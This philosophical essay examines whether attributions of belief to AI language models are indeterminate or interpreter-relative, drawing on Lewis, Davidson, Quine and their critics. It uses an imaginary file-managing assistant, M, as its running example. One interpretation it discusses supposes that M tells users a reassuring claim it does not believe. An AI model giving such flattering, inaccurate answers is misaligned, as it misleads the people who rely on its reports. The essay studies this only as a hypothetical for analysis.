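# Indeterminacy and interpreter-relativity in attributing beliefs to AI

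## What it means to say that a language model believes something

A belief attribution is a statement that a system believes some proposition, for instance that a language model believes Paris is the capital of France. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and the name also covers assistants built on such networks. People attribute beliefs to these assistants because it helps them explain and predict what the assistants do. It is less clear what makes such an attribution true. Two philosophical theses address cases in which two people know everything about a system and still disagree about what it believes. According to the thesis of indeterminacy, nothing makes one of the rival attributions the true one. According to the thesis of interpreter-relativity, there are truths about what the system believes, but only relative to an interpreter or an interpreter's standards.

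An imaginary assistant, M, manages files for a small company. When someone asks about a certain archive, M says that it duplicates files held elsewhere. Yet M always makes a backup before deleting the archive, however often the engineers rerun the task. Two of the engineers, Ann and Ben, disagree about whether M believes the archive is a duplicate. Ann concludes from M's statement that it does. Ben concludes from the backups that it does not, because backing up something that already exists twice would be wasted effort. Both have the same complete record of M's outputs and internal states, and they agree on every entry in it.

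Each can also account for the other's evidence. Ann thinks M wants to avoid even the smallest risk of losing data, which explains the backup. Ben thinks M wants to give users a short and reassuring answer, which explains the statement. So each has a complete interpretation, which assigns beliefs and desires to M and meanings to its words.

### Belief, desire and disposition

Philosophers call belief and desire propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains that the attitude matters as much as the proposition, since an AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal. To believe a proposition is, roughly, to take it to be true, and to desire it is to aim at making it true. Beliefs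 and desires produce actions together, which is why Ann and Ben can both explain the backup. Belief also comes in degrees, called credences when expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Ann and Ben could restate their disagreement as one about M's credence that the archive is a duplicate, which Ann would put close to 1 and Ben well below that.

A disposition is a tendency to act or react in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass is fragile even when nothing touches it, and Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. He contrasts dispositional attitudes like this belief with occurrent ones, which are active at a given time. In a neural network, the weights, which are the numbers set during training, would encode the dispositional attitudes, and the activations, which the network computes afresh for each text, would encode the occurrent ones.

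Ann and Ben agree about all of M's dispositions, including its dispositions to call the archive a duplicate and to copy it before deleting it. They disagree about which of these dispositions belief involves, and philosophical theories differ on what belief requires. Interpretationism is the view that to believe something is to be correctly interpretable as believing it. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) state a version that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this version, a system has mental states if attributing them yields efficient, accurate and robust predictions of its behaviour. The attributions then capture a "real pattern", which can be described more briefly than by a complete account of the system's physical parts. Keeling and Street compare this to the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells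 on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. A shape called a glider travels across the grid, and someone who has noticed it can predict a good deal without computing every cell.

Other philosophers hold that beliefs are internal representations, states inside the system that stand for the world's being a certain way and play the right role in what the system does. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the example of a user who tells a language model something personal, which the model refers to later in the conversation. An interpretationist might say that some mind-like entity formed a belief and used it. A representationalist might agree, but would also look for a representation with that content at work in the processing. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both representations and dispositions to act, but focus mainly on representations. Schwitzgebel, by contrast,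 argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* that actual and potential behaviour, together with conscious experience, entirely determine what a subject believes, whatever its deep cognitive or neural architecture.

The representational view does not settle the case of M, even though the engineers have looked inside and agree about what is there. Suppose they find one pattern of activity that tracks whether a file is a duplicate and shapes M's answers, and another that triggers the backup and does not respond to the first. Ann will call the first pattern the belief. Ben will say it is not a belief, because it has no influence on how M treats the archive. Chalmers notes that theories of representation mostly appeal to the information a state carries or to the use the system makes of it, and that theories based on use often leave many indeterminacies.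 So a representationalist also needs a standard for picking out the right interpretation.

### Radical interpretation

In the 1970s the American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked what such a standard would look like. Their problem, called radical interpretation, is to work out a system's beliefs, desires and meanings without taking any of them as known.

Davidson imagines an interpreter who must make sense of speakers of a wholly unfamiliar language by observing what they say and when. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson allows this interpreter one assumption, that a speaker who utters or assents to a sentence holds it true on that occasion. Suppose a woman says "Es regnet" while it is raining. She holds the sentence true partly because of what the words mean in her language and partly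 because of what she believes about the weather. The interpreter could infer either the meaning or the belief from the other, but begins with neither. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter takes the speaker to be a rational agent whose beliefs and desires are intelligible and more or less like the interpreter's own. That fixes the belief (she thinks it is raining) and gives a first guess at the meaning of the sentence, which further occasions can confirm or overturn.

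The same difficulty arises with M. Suppose M uses "duplicate" for any file that shares its name with another file. Then its answer is sincere and its backup is sensible, and Ann has attributed the wrong belief to it because she misunderstood what it meant by "duplicate."

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more to start with. He supposes that we know the whole physical truth about a subject called Karl, including every particle, every movement, his entire history, and how he would have behaved had things been different. From these facts we are to "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how anyone could find them out, and his all-knowing interpreter dramatises that question. He presupposes that two Karls who were physically exactly alike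 could not differ in what they believe. So if the physical facts leave some of Karl's beliefs undetermined, nothing else determines them, and those beliefs are indeterminate.

Getting from physical facts to beliefs requires principles that connect the two, and Lewis proposes six. Ann and Ben disagree because they rely on different ones. Ann relies on the Manifestation Principle, under which Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he would say, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy. Ben relies on the Rationalization Principle, under which the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for his behaviour. In decision-theoretic terms, what he does should have the highest expected utility among his options. The other four principles are a form of charity that allows for errors that Karl's evidence and training make understandable, a requirement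 that his speech fit a convention of truthfulness, a preference for simple and finite rules of grammar, and a requirement that his beliefs be the same whether expressed in his language or ours.

Lewis would not give Ann's evidence any special standing. He complains that Davidson's procedure puts too much emphasis on language as a sign of belief and too little on nonverbal behaviour. He prefers to start with all of Karl's behaviour, including speech, and settle the meanings of Karl's words afterwards. This does not decide the matter in Ben's favour, though, because M's answer is also behaviour, and Ben's interpretation has to supply a good reason for it.

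The method also does not guarantee a single result. Lewis grants that sometimes no interpretation fits every principle perfectly, and that different ways of balancing the principles then give different compromises. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Ann and Ben may have found two such compromises. But Lewis refuses to accept that two interpretations differing in more than details of grammar and word reference could both fit all the principles perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that the list of principles was incomplete. Later, in the *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically, in terms that would suit Karl only if Karl were a unique being. It is hard to say what the others of M's kind would be. They might be other conversations with the same network, other networks,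 or even the people whose writing M learned from.

### What engineers can observe

Lewis's ideal interpreter knows all the physical facts about a person, which nobody does in practice. Researchers studying a language model can come closer to that position. Chalmers describes a third project, computational interpretation, which starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Researchers can know nearly all of this, and they can find out what the network would do under other conditions by running it.

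Outputs are the most familiar evidence. M's outputs include the text it writes and the commands it issues to copy or delete a file. Ann's and Ben's evidence consists of such outputs.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, and a program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Ann might see that the network gave "duplicate" a probability of 0.93 after the words "The archive is a". This is the probability that the word comes next, and it may be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the archive, such as the user's having just used the word. It would therefore be a mistake to treat it as M's credence that the archive is a duplicate.

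Researchers can also record the internal activity that leads to the probabilities. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a series of blocks that update it. In each block, the attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part combines and enriches the information in the vector. Given "Michael Jordan plays", the network carries information about "Michael" forward to "Jordan", combines the two, retrieves an association with basketball and passes this on to the last position, where "basketball" becomes a likely next word. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each of which carries 128 numbers. To make sense of this much activity, researchers train probes, small classifiers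 that read a property, such as truth, from it.

Even with all these numbers, Ann and Ben would still need a rule for inferring "M believes the archive is a duplicate" from them. According to Chalmers, nobody yet has anything close to a complete theory that would supply such a rule.

### Diagnoses of the disagreement

There are several ways to explain how Ann and Ben can know the same things and reach opposite conclusions:

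- There is a hidden fact. One of them is right about M, but the evidence does not settle which, a situation that philosophers call underdetermination. Since the two engineers already have all the data, what they lack is presumably the correct theory of how such data make up a belief.
- There is no fact. Nothing makes Ann's interpretation true rather than Ben's, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued about rival translations of a language.
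- There is a fact relative to each of them. M believes the archive is a duplicate relative to Ann or her standards and does not believe it relative to Ben or his, which is the kind of view that the philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry defends.
- Ann and Ben are answering two different questions. In that case both may be right, and their conclusions only look incompatible.

It makes sense to check first whether Ann and Ben are answering different questions. If they are, there is no disagreement to explain, whether by saying that the fact is hidden, that there is no fact, or that the fact is relative to an interpreter.

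### Belief and quasi-belief

Ann and Ben might mean different things by "believe". Ann may mean only that it works well to treat M as a believer, while Ben means that M lacks something a human believer has. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets this issue aside by arguing that we can understand the language models we interact with as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He says a system quasi-believes a proposition if its behaviour allows us to interpret it as believing that proposition, according to an "appropriate interpretation scheme" (quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, 2025). Interpretationists define belief itself in the same way, but they offer the definition as a theory of what belief is, whereas Chalmers is stipulating the meaning of a new word. He deliberately leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs,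 as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out.

Chalmers admits that it takes little to have a quasi-belief. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain layout. Congdon objects that such a broad notion hardly improves our understanding of language models, and that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. This objection is fair if the aim is to learn what kind of thing a language model is. Ann and Ben have a narrower aim, and the broad notion is useful to them because it lets them ask whether M quasi-believes that the archive is a duplicate without comparing M to human minds.

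Ann and Ben will still disagree, because the definition of quasi-belief refers to an appropriate scheme and they use different ones. Ann's scheme gives most weight to M's statements, while Ben's gives most weight to what M does with files. They could end the disagreement by using a separate word for each scheme. But if they want to know what M quasi-believes, without qualification, they need to know which scheme is appropriate. The possibilities are the same as they were for belief. Perhaps exactly one scheme is appropriate and neither engineer can tell which, perhaps nothing favours either scheme, or perhaps each is appropriate for the interpreter who uses it.

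### Different subjects

The name "M" is another possible source of confusion, because several things could answer to it. Beckmann and Butlin set out the candidates that Chalmers considers:

- the model, an abstract function that the network's architecture and weights define;
- a physical instance, a particular piece of hardware that runs the model for a time;
- a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware;
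- a thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the history of the conversation from the one before.

Chalmers looks for something that processes what users type and produces the replies, lasts through a conversation, and forms a unified system whose coherent beliefs and desires are the ones it appears to have. The model fails because it is an abstract object, does not change as a conversation proceeds, and behaves very differently across contexts. Physical instances fail because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single machine serves many conversations at once. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* relays Chalmers's comparison with the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which runs on machines around the world but still counts as one persisting virtual object. This supports choosing virtual instances, but some services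 switch models mid-conversation, and it seems odd to say that the user has then begun talking to somebody else, so Chalmers settles on the thread.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the thread and the other candidates, arguing that only a written record connects one step of a conversation to the next. He regards the lasting conversational partner as an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much richer information from token to token than a transcript could preserve. They think this favours the virtual instance, even when a service changes models, but they also see promise in views on which a model's persona helps define the subject. Keeling and Street locate the subject in the character, the person-like figure that emerges in the exchange between user and model. The dispute is unresolved, and Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single answer may be clearly correct.

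This could produce a disagreement like Ann and Ben's. Suppose that the company's software sends users' questions to a small, fast network and file operations to a larger one, and passes the conversation history between them. If the subject is the thread, the same subject called the archive a duplicate and backed it up. If the subject is the virtual instance, one subject called the archive a duplicate and another backed it up, so Ann may be right about the first and Ben about the second.

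By "M" Ann might also mean the helpful assistant, a character that the network portrays, while Ben means the network. Their claims could then both be true. Keeling and Street imagine two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, one of whom, Roberta, plays a Ruthless Queen who thinks life was better before bards came to court. One observer can say that the queen disapproves of bards, and another that Roberta has nothing against them, without contradicting each other. Keeling and Street deny that the queen has a mind, since the minds of the two players explain the game more simply, but they argue that characters in conversations with language models are different.

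### Different contexts

Even when both engineers mean the same subject, its beliefs may change. Lewis includes a degree and a time in every attribution, so that Karl believes such a thing, to such a degree, at such a time. Beliefs can change much faster in a language model than in a person, because what the model does depends heavily on the text in its context. For example, if the warning that the catalogue contains mistakes appears only in the instructions for deleting files, and M has not read it when answering questions, M could believe the archive is a duplicate when a user asks about it but doubt this when it comes to delete it. Alternatively, Ann may be reporting an occurrent judgement, active while M answers, and Ben may be reporting a standing disposition.

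Congdon thinks changes of this sort count against talk of quasi-beliefs altogether. He observes that the model's quasi-beliefs invert at once when it is told to act as a villain, so they seem to be predictions tied to a context rather than psychological states. The objection has some force where a prompt does reverse everything, but it doesn't favour Ann over Ben. If M's states change too easily to count as beliefs, then Ann is wrong to attribute the belief, and Ben is right to deny it but wrong to suppose that M has other beliefs that explain the backup.

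### Why these cases support neither thesis

Two belief attributions can seem to conflict when they leave out the subject or the time. Similarly, if someone in London says "It is raining" on the telephone and someone in Madrid says "It is not raining", each can accept what the other says once both name the place. There is still a fact about the weather in each city, and it does not depend on who describes it. Ann and Ben can do the same by specifying the subject and the time. "The instance that answered the user believed the archive was a duplicate" and "The instance that deleted the archive did not believe this" are compatible, and both may be true without qualification. They are therefore not a case of indeterminacy, which requires rival attributions with nothing to make one of them the true one. Nor are they a case of interpreter-relativity, which requires the truth of the same attribution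 to vary with the interpreter or the interpreter's standards. Only the subject or the moment varies here, and Ann should give the same answers as Ben once she knows which subject and moment he has in mind.

The interpreter does choose the subject, as a defender of interpreter-relativity might point out, but that choice doesn't make the subject's beliefs relative to the interpreter. An astronomer chooses which planet to weigh, and the planet's mass doesn't depend on that choice. It may also be indeterminate which candidate the name "M" refers to. The sentence "M believes the archive is a duplicate" might then have no settled truth value, but only because of the name, and each candidate could still definitely have or lack the belief.

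A case could support either thesis only if it rules out these ways for Ann and Ben to agree. Suppose one network handles the whole conversation under unchanged instructions, and M calls the archive a duplicate seconds before making the backup. Both engineers say their claims are about the thread at that moment. Ann still holds that M believes the archive is a duplicate, and Ben still denies it.

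## Quine's argument that there is no fact of the matter

Ann and Ben now agree on which subject and which moment they mean, but still disagree about what M believes. The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known argument that in such a case there may be no fact for either side to be right about. He starts with translation and turns to belief only at the end.

### The field linguist

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. With no interpreter, the linguist can observe only what affects the speakers' senses and what they then say and do. Quine calls this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation.

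To test a translation, the linguist has to ask questions. Suppose the language has one-word sentences meaning "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Someone who sees a white rabbit will volunteer only one of them, so the linguist could not learn just by listening that people who say "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". The linguist therefore asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether people agree, disagree or do neither. At first, the linguist also has to guess which answers mean "yes" and "no". If the two usual answers are "evet" and "yok", the linguist can repeat people's own remarks back to them, and whichever answer this tends to produce probably means "yes".

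Quine uses such answers to construct a scientific substitute for meaning, which he calls stimulus meaning. The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, is the class of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. A stimulation prompts assent if the speaker would dissent when asked after some other stimulation, and then assent when asked again after this one. The negative stimulus meaning is the corresponding class for dissent, and the stimulus meaning is the pair of these classes. The stimulations are patterns of light reaching the eye, sounds reaching the ear and so on. Quine uses these patterns rather than objects such as rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one.

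"Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if whatever prompts the native speaker to accept or reject one also prompts the linguist to accept or reject the other. Quine regards the claim that they have the same stimulus meaning as a genuine hypothesis, which may be false. The linguist can also identify some logical words from behaviour. An expression means "not" if adding it to a short sentence that people accept gives one that they reject, and vice versa. It means "and" if people accept a compound formed with it exactly when they accept both parts.

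Linguists cannot translate most sentences using these tests alone. To translate a remark about ancestors or the causes of disease, a linguist has to divide sentences into words and guess which English words and constructions correspond to them. Quine calls these guesses analytical hypotheses. Together they form a translation manual, which consists of a dictionary and a grammar and supplies an English sentence for every sentence of the native language. He claims that linguists could write different manuals that all fit everything any speaker would say under any stimulation, yet translate the same sentence in ways that are not even roughly equivalent. He writes that when the tests don't settle a translation, there is no "objective matter to be right or wrong about".

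### What "gavagai" refers to

Quine's famous example is the word "gavagai". Even if "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match perfectly as sentences, the word might refer to rabbits, to brief temporal stages of rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. A rabbit stage and rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is, and anyone who points at the rabbit also points at them, so pointing doesn't settle what the word refers to.

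The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes suggests that "gavagai" refers to the whole rabbit only if the linguist translates a certain native expression as "is the same as". If the linguist instead translates it as "belongs to the same rabbit as", the same answer fits the hypothesis that "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts. The linguist can keep either translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of the words for identity, number and so on.

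Any real linguist would choose "rabbit", following the maxim that short words usually stand for conspicuous whole things. Quine accepts the maxim as a practical aid but denies that it describes a law of speech behaviour. People who think it must lead to the true answer may be imagining meanings as exhibits in a museum and words as their labels. Quine dismisses this picture as a myth (quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies*, 2013).

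Many critics tried to solve the rabbit puzzle, hoping to refute the whole doctrine. Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, replied that they had mistaken its role. The example shows at most the inscrutability of reference, meaning that nothing settles what a word refers to. It does not show that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate, since "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" have the same stimulus meaning as sentences, so any of them can translate "Gavagai".

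### A proxy function

Suppose M manages files 1, 2 and 3, which it calls Archive, Ledger and Roster, respectively. A proxy function assigns each object exactly one object as its proxy, and no two objects share a proxy. Suppose file 2 is the proxy of file 1, file 3 is the proxy of file 2, and file 1 is the proxy of file 3. We can then reinterpret M's words so that each name refers to the proxy of what it usually refers to, and each predicate is true of the proxies of the things it is usually true of.

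| M's expression | Usual interpretation | Interpretation by proxies |
|---|---|---|
| "Archive" | file 1 | file 2 |
| "Ledger" | file 2 | file 3 |
| "Roster" | file 3 | file 1 |
| "is a duplicate" | true of file 1 | true of file 2 |
| "is older than" | true of 2 and 1, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 | true of 3 and 2, 2 and 1, 3 and 1 |

"Archive is a duplicate" is true on both interpretations. On the usual one, "Archive" refers to file 1, which is a duplicate. On the other, "Archive" refers to file 2, and the predicate is reinterpreted to be true of file 2. "Ledger is a duplicate" is false on both interpretations. "Ledger is older than Archive" is true on both, and is about files 2 and 1 on the usual interpretation and files 3 and 2 on the other.

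This works for any number of objects. Let f be the proxy function, a the object a name usually refers to, and F the set of things a predicate is usually true of. Then a belongs to F exactly when f(a) belongs to the set of proxies of F's members, because no two objects share a proxy. Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep their truth values, since every file is the proxy of exactly one file.

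The change of interpretation therefore affects only which files the sentences are about, not which sentences are true, or which sentences M accepts and under what conditions. So it cannot turn Ann's interpretation into Ben's. Ann thinks M holds "The archive is a duplicate" true and Ben thinks it does not, whichever file "the archive" refers to. Quine says the same of a similar case, in which words for expressions are reinterpreted as referring to the expressions' Gödel numbers (numbers that logicians assign to expressions as a code). He classes this case strictly as inscrutability of reference, which is the basis of his further doctrine that reference is relative to a background language.

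Sometimes reinterpreting words does change a whole sentence. Quine discusses an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman about translating arithmetic into set theory. John von Neumann identified each number with the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 5. Ernst Zermelo identified each number after 0 with the set containing only the number before it, so the only member of 5 is 4. "3 is a member of 5" is therefore true in von Neumann's translation and false in Zermelo's. Quine admits that the example has limited force, because the sentence makes no sense in ordinary arithmetic and nobody uses it there.

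### From underdetermination to indeterminacy

The main argument for the indeterminacy of whole sentences starts from Quine's assumption that two physical theories, A and B, could contradict each other and yet fit every possible observation, including those nobody ever makes. In Newton's physics, for example, theory A could say that the centre of the solar system is at rest in absolute space, while theory B says that it drifts through absolute space at a constant velocity and that everything else shares that drift. No observation could distinguish the two, because only accelerations and relative motions have observable effects.

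Suppose we accept A and meet a foreign physicist who says that the centre of the solar system is "vok". We could translate "vok" as "at rest" and conclude that she believes A. We could also translate it as "moving with the general drift", adjust our translations of her other words for motion, and conclude that she believes B. Her observation reports would be translated the same way in both cases. Quine points out that in such cases showing her new data would not help us choose between the translations, since A and B fit all possible data. Asking her about theory would not help either, because we would have to translate her answers with one manual or the other.

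We would normally prefer the simpler manual, which here is the one that attributes A. But Quine thinks in some cases each manual might need slightly awkward translations at different points, leaving the two about equally good. We would then use whichever we happened to think of first.

Quine insists that the indeterminacy of translation "is additional" to the ordinary underdetermination of physical theory by observation. Observation leaves us free to choose between A and B as our own physics. Even after we accept A, and so take a position on everything in nature, including the foreign physicist's body and brain, we are still free to say that she believes A or that she believes B.

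The last step of Quine's argument relies on physicalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that nothing in the world changes without some physical change, so either the physical facts determine the facts about a subject or there are no such facts. If the physical facts fit both manuals, they do not determine which is correct, and no further fact could. This would hold even for an all-knowing translator, and Byrne remarks in *Interpretivism* that the translator could be God.

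For Quine, how much indeterminacy of translation someone must accept depends on how much they think observation leaves open. Someone who thinks it leaves open only the most speculative physics need accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. Quine himself thought it leaves open even everyday claims about ordinary bodies, so he took the translation of those claims to be indeterminate too.

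The weakest premise is that rival manuals could fit all the physical facts. Quine never produced such a pair for a real language, explaining in *Word and Object* that it would take a complete second effort of translation. The philosopher Robert Kirk makes a related objection, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that matching observation sentences leads to indeterminacy only if those matches are the only facts about translation, and that anyone who grants this has already granted indeterminacy, so the comparison with physics adds nothing. Kirk seems right that the comparison cannot establish indeterminacy on its own. It shows how two manuals could both fit what a speaker observes and says, but not that they would both fit everything else about the speaker. Quine later called indeterminacy a "conjecture" (Hossein Khani, *Quine and First-Person Authority*), although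 he never gave it up.

### From meaning to belief

For simple cases, Quine can explain belief in terms of stimulus meaning. "He believes there is a rabbit there" means roughly that, if asked, he would assent to some sentence that has the same stimulus meaning for him as "There's a rabbit" has for us. We can even say that a dog believes it, if we accept a non-verbal tendency to single out rabbits in place of assent. These explanations work less well the further the believed sentence is from what the believer can observe.

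Belief is then as indeterminate as translation. Suppose there were always a definite fact about which things a speaker believes to be rabbits. We could then translate a word as "rabbit" if and only if the speaker were disposed to apply it to all and only those things. Definite facts about belief would thus give us definite facts about translation, so if translation is indeterminate, there cannot always be a definite fact about what a speaker believes.

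Quine adds another reason for doubt in a section of *Word and Object* called "The Double Standard". When we quote someone directly, we report the sounds they made, almost as we might report a bird call. When we paraphrase them, we imagine ourselves in their state of mind and say what would then be natural for us. Quine calls this "an essentially dramatic act", and thinks we do the same when we attribute beliefs, even to a mouse. How far our words may depart from the speaker's depends on why we are reporting them, so the same report may count as true for one purpose and false for another. He says we often cannot say whether such a report is true, even when we know all its circumstances and purposes.

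Quine considers talk of beliefs indispensable in practice and does not propose that we give it up. Under his double standard, we may speak of beliefs and desires in everyday life and when sorting out verbal confusions, but we should mention only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms when describing "the true and ultimate structure of reality". Ann and Ben may therefore continue to attribute beliefs to M where this helps them run the company's files, but on Quine's view they should not expect the correct scientific description of M to include M's beliefs.

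They may agree about what "The archive is a duplicate" means but disagree about whether M accepts it or says it only to reassure the user, so their dispute is not quite about translation. Quine sets liars aside when he explains belief as a disposition to assent, and he lists lying among the extra difficulties about belief. Applying his argument to M requires rival assignments of beliefs and desires that fit all the facts, and there are exact numerical examples of such ties. If M had such rival assignments, physicalism would again imply that there is no fact of the matter about which is correct.

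### Chomsky and the charge that nothing is special about translation

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had discovered nothing peculiar to meaning. He argued that every theory goes beyond its evidence, yet we do not conclude that there are no facts about tables and trees, so we should not conclude that there are none about meaning. McGinn presses the same objection in *Determinacy of Translation*, arguing that the mere possibility that other people mean undetached rabbit parts is no better reason to take that idea seriously than we have for supposing that newly observed electrons might be positively charged.

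Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished choosing a physical theory, which settles what electrons are like, from choosing a translation manual, which remains open after we have chosen the physical theory. Two people who accept the same complete physical description of the world cannot disagree about an electron's charge, because the description includes it, but they could still disagree about what a foreigner's word means.

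The reply works only if the physical facts really do fail to decide between the translation manuals. Chomsky can accept that physical facts fix all facts about meaning, and add that they do so through brain mechanisms that linguists have yet to describe. The conflict between the manuals would then be ordinary underdetermination. Quine wanted to keep a speaker's individual wiring out of the theory of meaning because people learn a language from what others can observe. That is a reason to expect speakers to match in their outward use of language, but it doesn't show that there are no further facts about what each of them means. Byrne sees verificationism, the idea that a claim nobody could check states no fact, in Quine's reason for thinking that only dispositions to behave could determine meaning.

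Quine has a better defence in the 1970 paper, where he says that hidden facts about the brain are not the issue. We may expect different physical mechanisms behind mental states that really are different, but it doesn't follow that every distinction we can express in everyday talk about the mind corresponds to a physical difference. This moves the burden of proof back to Chomsky, who needs to identify a physical fact that favours one manual, though it doesn't show that there is no such fact.

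### Evans and the structure of the speaker

The British philosopher Gareth Evans tried to say what kind of fact could settle what a word refers to. In *Identity and Predication* (1975), he argued that a theory of meaning should explain how speakers can understand new combinations of familiar words, as well as pair sentences with translations. Suppose speakers accept "White gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but reject it when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" referred to rabbit parts, the white foot should be enough for them to accept it. If it refers to whole rabbits, we can explain the pattern by giving each word a single contribution to the meaning, which gives us some reason to think that the speakers' ability to understand the phrase has the same structure.

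A Quinean can reply by also translating "white" differently, as "part of a white animal". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway defend replies of this kind, which hold that some alternative set of translations will always fit, however complicated or odd. Evans would object that if "white" needs one translation in talk of rabbits and another in talk of paper, the translation manual contains a distinction that may not match anything in how the speakers learned or use the word.

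That is a strong objection to irregular manuals, but it does not apply to the proxy function, because the interpretation by proxies is regular. Each of M's words still has a single dictionary entry, and the words combine as before. If engineers found one internal state at work whenever M used the word "duplicate", it would fit both interpretations equally well. To exclude the proxies, one would have to appeal to something else, such as the fact that file 1, and not file 2, helped cause M to use the name "Archive". This physical fact favours the usual interpretation if reference has to follow causes, but a Quinean will ask for a reason to accept that condition.

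Evans's approach is more promising for whole sentences, because rival translation manuals for them may require different structures in the speaker. Quine's argument gives no reason to think they never do.

### Searle and what we know of our own meanings

John Searle rejects Quine's argument in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987). He notes that Quine begins by considering only external stimuli and dispositions to make sounds, with no thoughts or inner meanings between them. Searle says that if the argument is valid, there is no difference for him between meaning rabbit and meaning rabbit stage, but he knows from his own case that there is. He therefore treats the argument as a reductio ad absurdum, in which the absurd conclusion shows that the behaviourist assumptions are false. In *Consciousness and Language* (2002), he adds that Quine's argument, if correct, would apply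 to beliefs and desires as well as to words.

*Objections to Quine* (2017), a set of course notes on Searle's essay, explains why Searle also thinks Chomsky's objection fails. Chomsky assumes there are psychological facts about meaning beyond behaviour, but Quine rules out such facts from the start. Saying that the evidence merely fails to reveal them therefore doesn't answer Quine. Searle thinks one has to show that they exist, and that each of us can do so by considering what we mean.

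Quine thinks indeterminacy applies to our own language too. Hossein Khani quotes Quine's method for producing it in English, which is to translate an English sentence into the foreign language with one manual and back with its rival. Searle may object that he knows he means rabbits by "rabbit". A Quinean can accept the sentence "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" as true, because it remains true under every systematic reinterpretation. If "rabbit" refers to rabbit stages, then so does "rabbits" at the end of the sentence, and a matching change in the interpretation of "mean" keeps the whole sentence true. Searle can also still distinguish between rabbits and rabbit stages, since the two English expressions have different uses, but his confidence that they differ doesn't settle what either expression refers to.

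Hossein Khani goes further and says that Searle is asking Quine to admit facts about meaning beyond the physical facts. This seems unfair, because Searle considers consciousness a biological property of the brain, like digestion in the stomach. He can therefore say that meanings depend on physical facts about brains that Quine leaves out by attending to behaviour. They still disagree about whether introspection reveals facts that fix meaning, or only shows that we use our own words competently. Hossein Khani grants that Quine needs some account of why people speak with special authority about what they mean, and proposes one that is neutral about whether determinate meanings exist.

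### Full access to a language model

Chomsky's and Evans's objections both appeal to facts inside the speaker, which Quine's linguist never sees. M's engineers can see such facts about M, so one might expect indeterminacy to disappear for a language model.

Quine's conclusion already covers all the physical facts that rival interpretations have to fit, including the weights, so access to the weights does not answer him by itself. If the engineers found a pattern of activity that appears whenever M processes text about rabbits, it would not favour rabbits over rabbit stages or rabbit parts, because the same texts are about those too. Suppressing the pattern and finding that M stops talking about rabbits would not favour one interpretation either.

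But the engineers can use M's weights to test whether two particular interpretations are tied. Ben says that M calls the archive a duplicate to reassure the user. If he is right, a change in the user's need for reassurance should affect the processing that produces the answer, and the engineers can check whether it does. Two interpretations that fit all of M's outputs may not fit its internal workings equally well, in which case one of them was never a rival in Quine's sense. Quine could set this possibility aside for people, since nobody can examine a brain in such detail. Anyone who applies his argument to M has to show that the interpretations still fit equally well after M's internal workings have been examined.

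Language models also differ from Quine's native speakers in a way that may increase the indeterminacy. His linguist starts from sentences that people accept or reject in response to what they see and hear, and Quine says that the more directly a sentence depends on non-verbal stimulation, the less its translations can differ. A model that receives only text has no non-verbal stimulation. For M, the nearest equivalent to seeing a rabbit is receiving a list of the files on a disk, which is more text to interpret. Models that also process images or sound are closer to Quine's speakers, because one can show them a picture of a rabbit and ask about it. The engineers avoid most of these difficulties by assuming that M's English words mean what theirs do. Quine thinks we assume the same about our neighbours, and drop the assumption when it would make them say something too silly.

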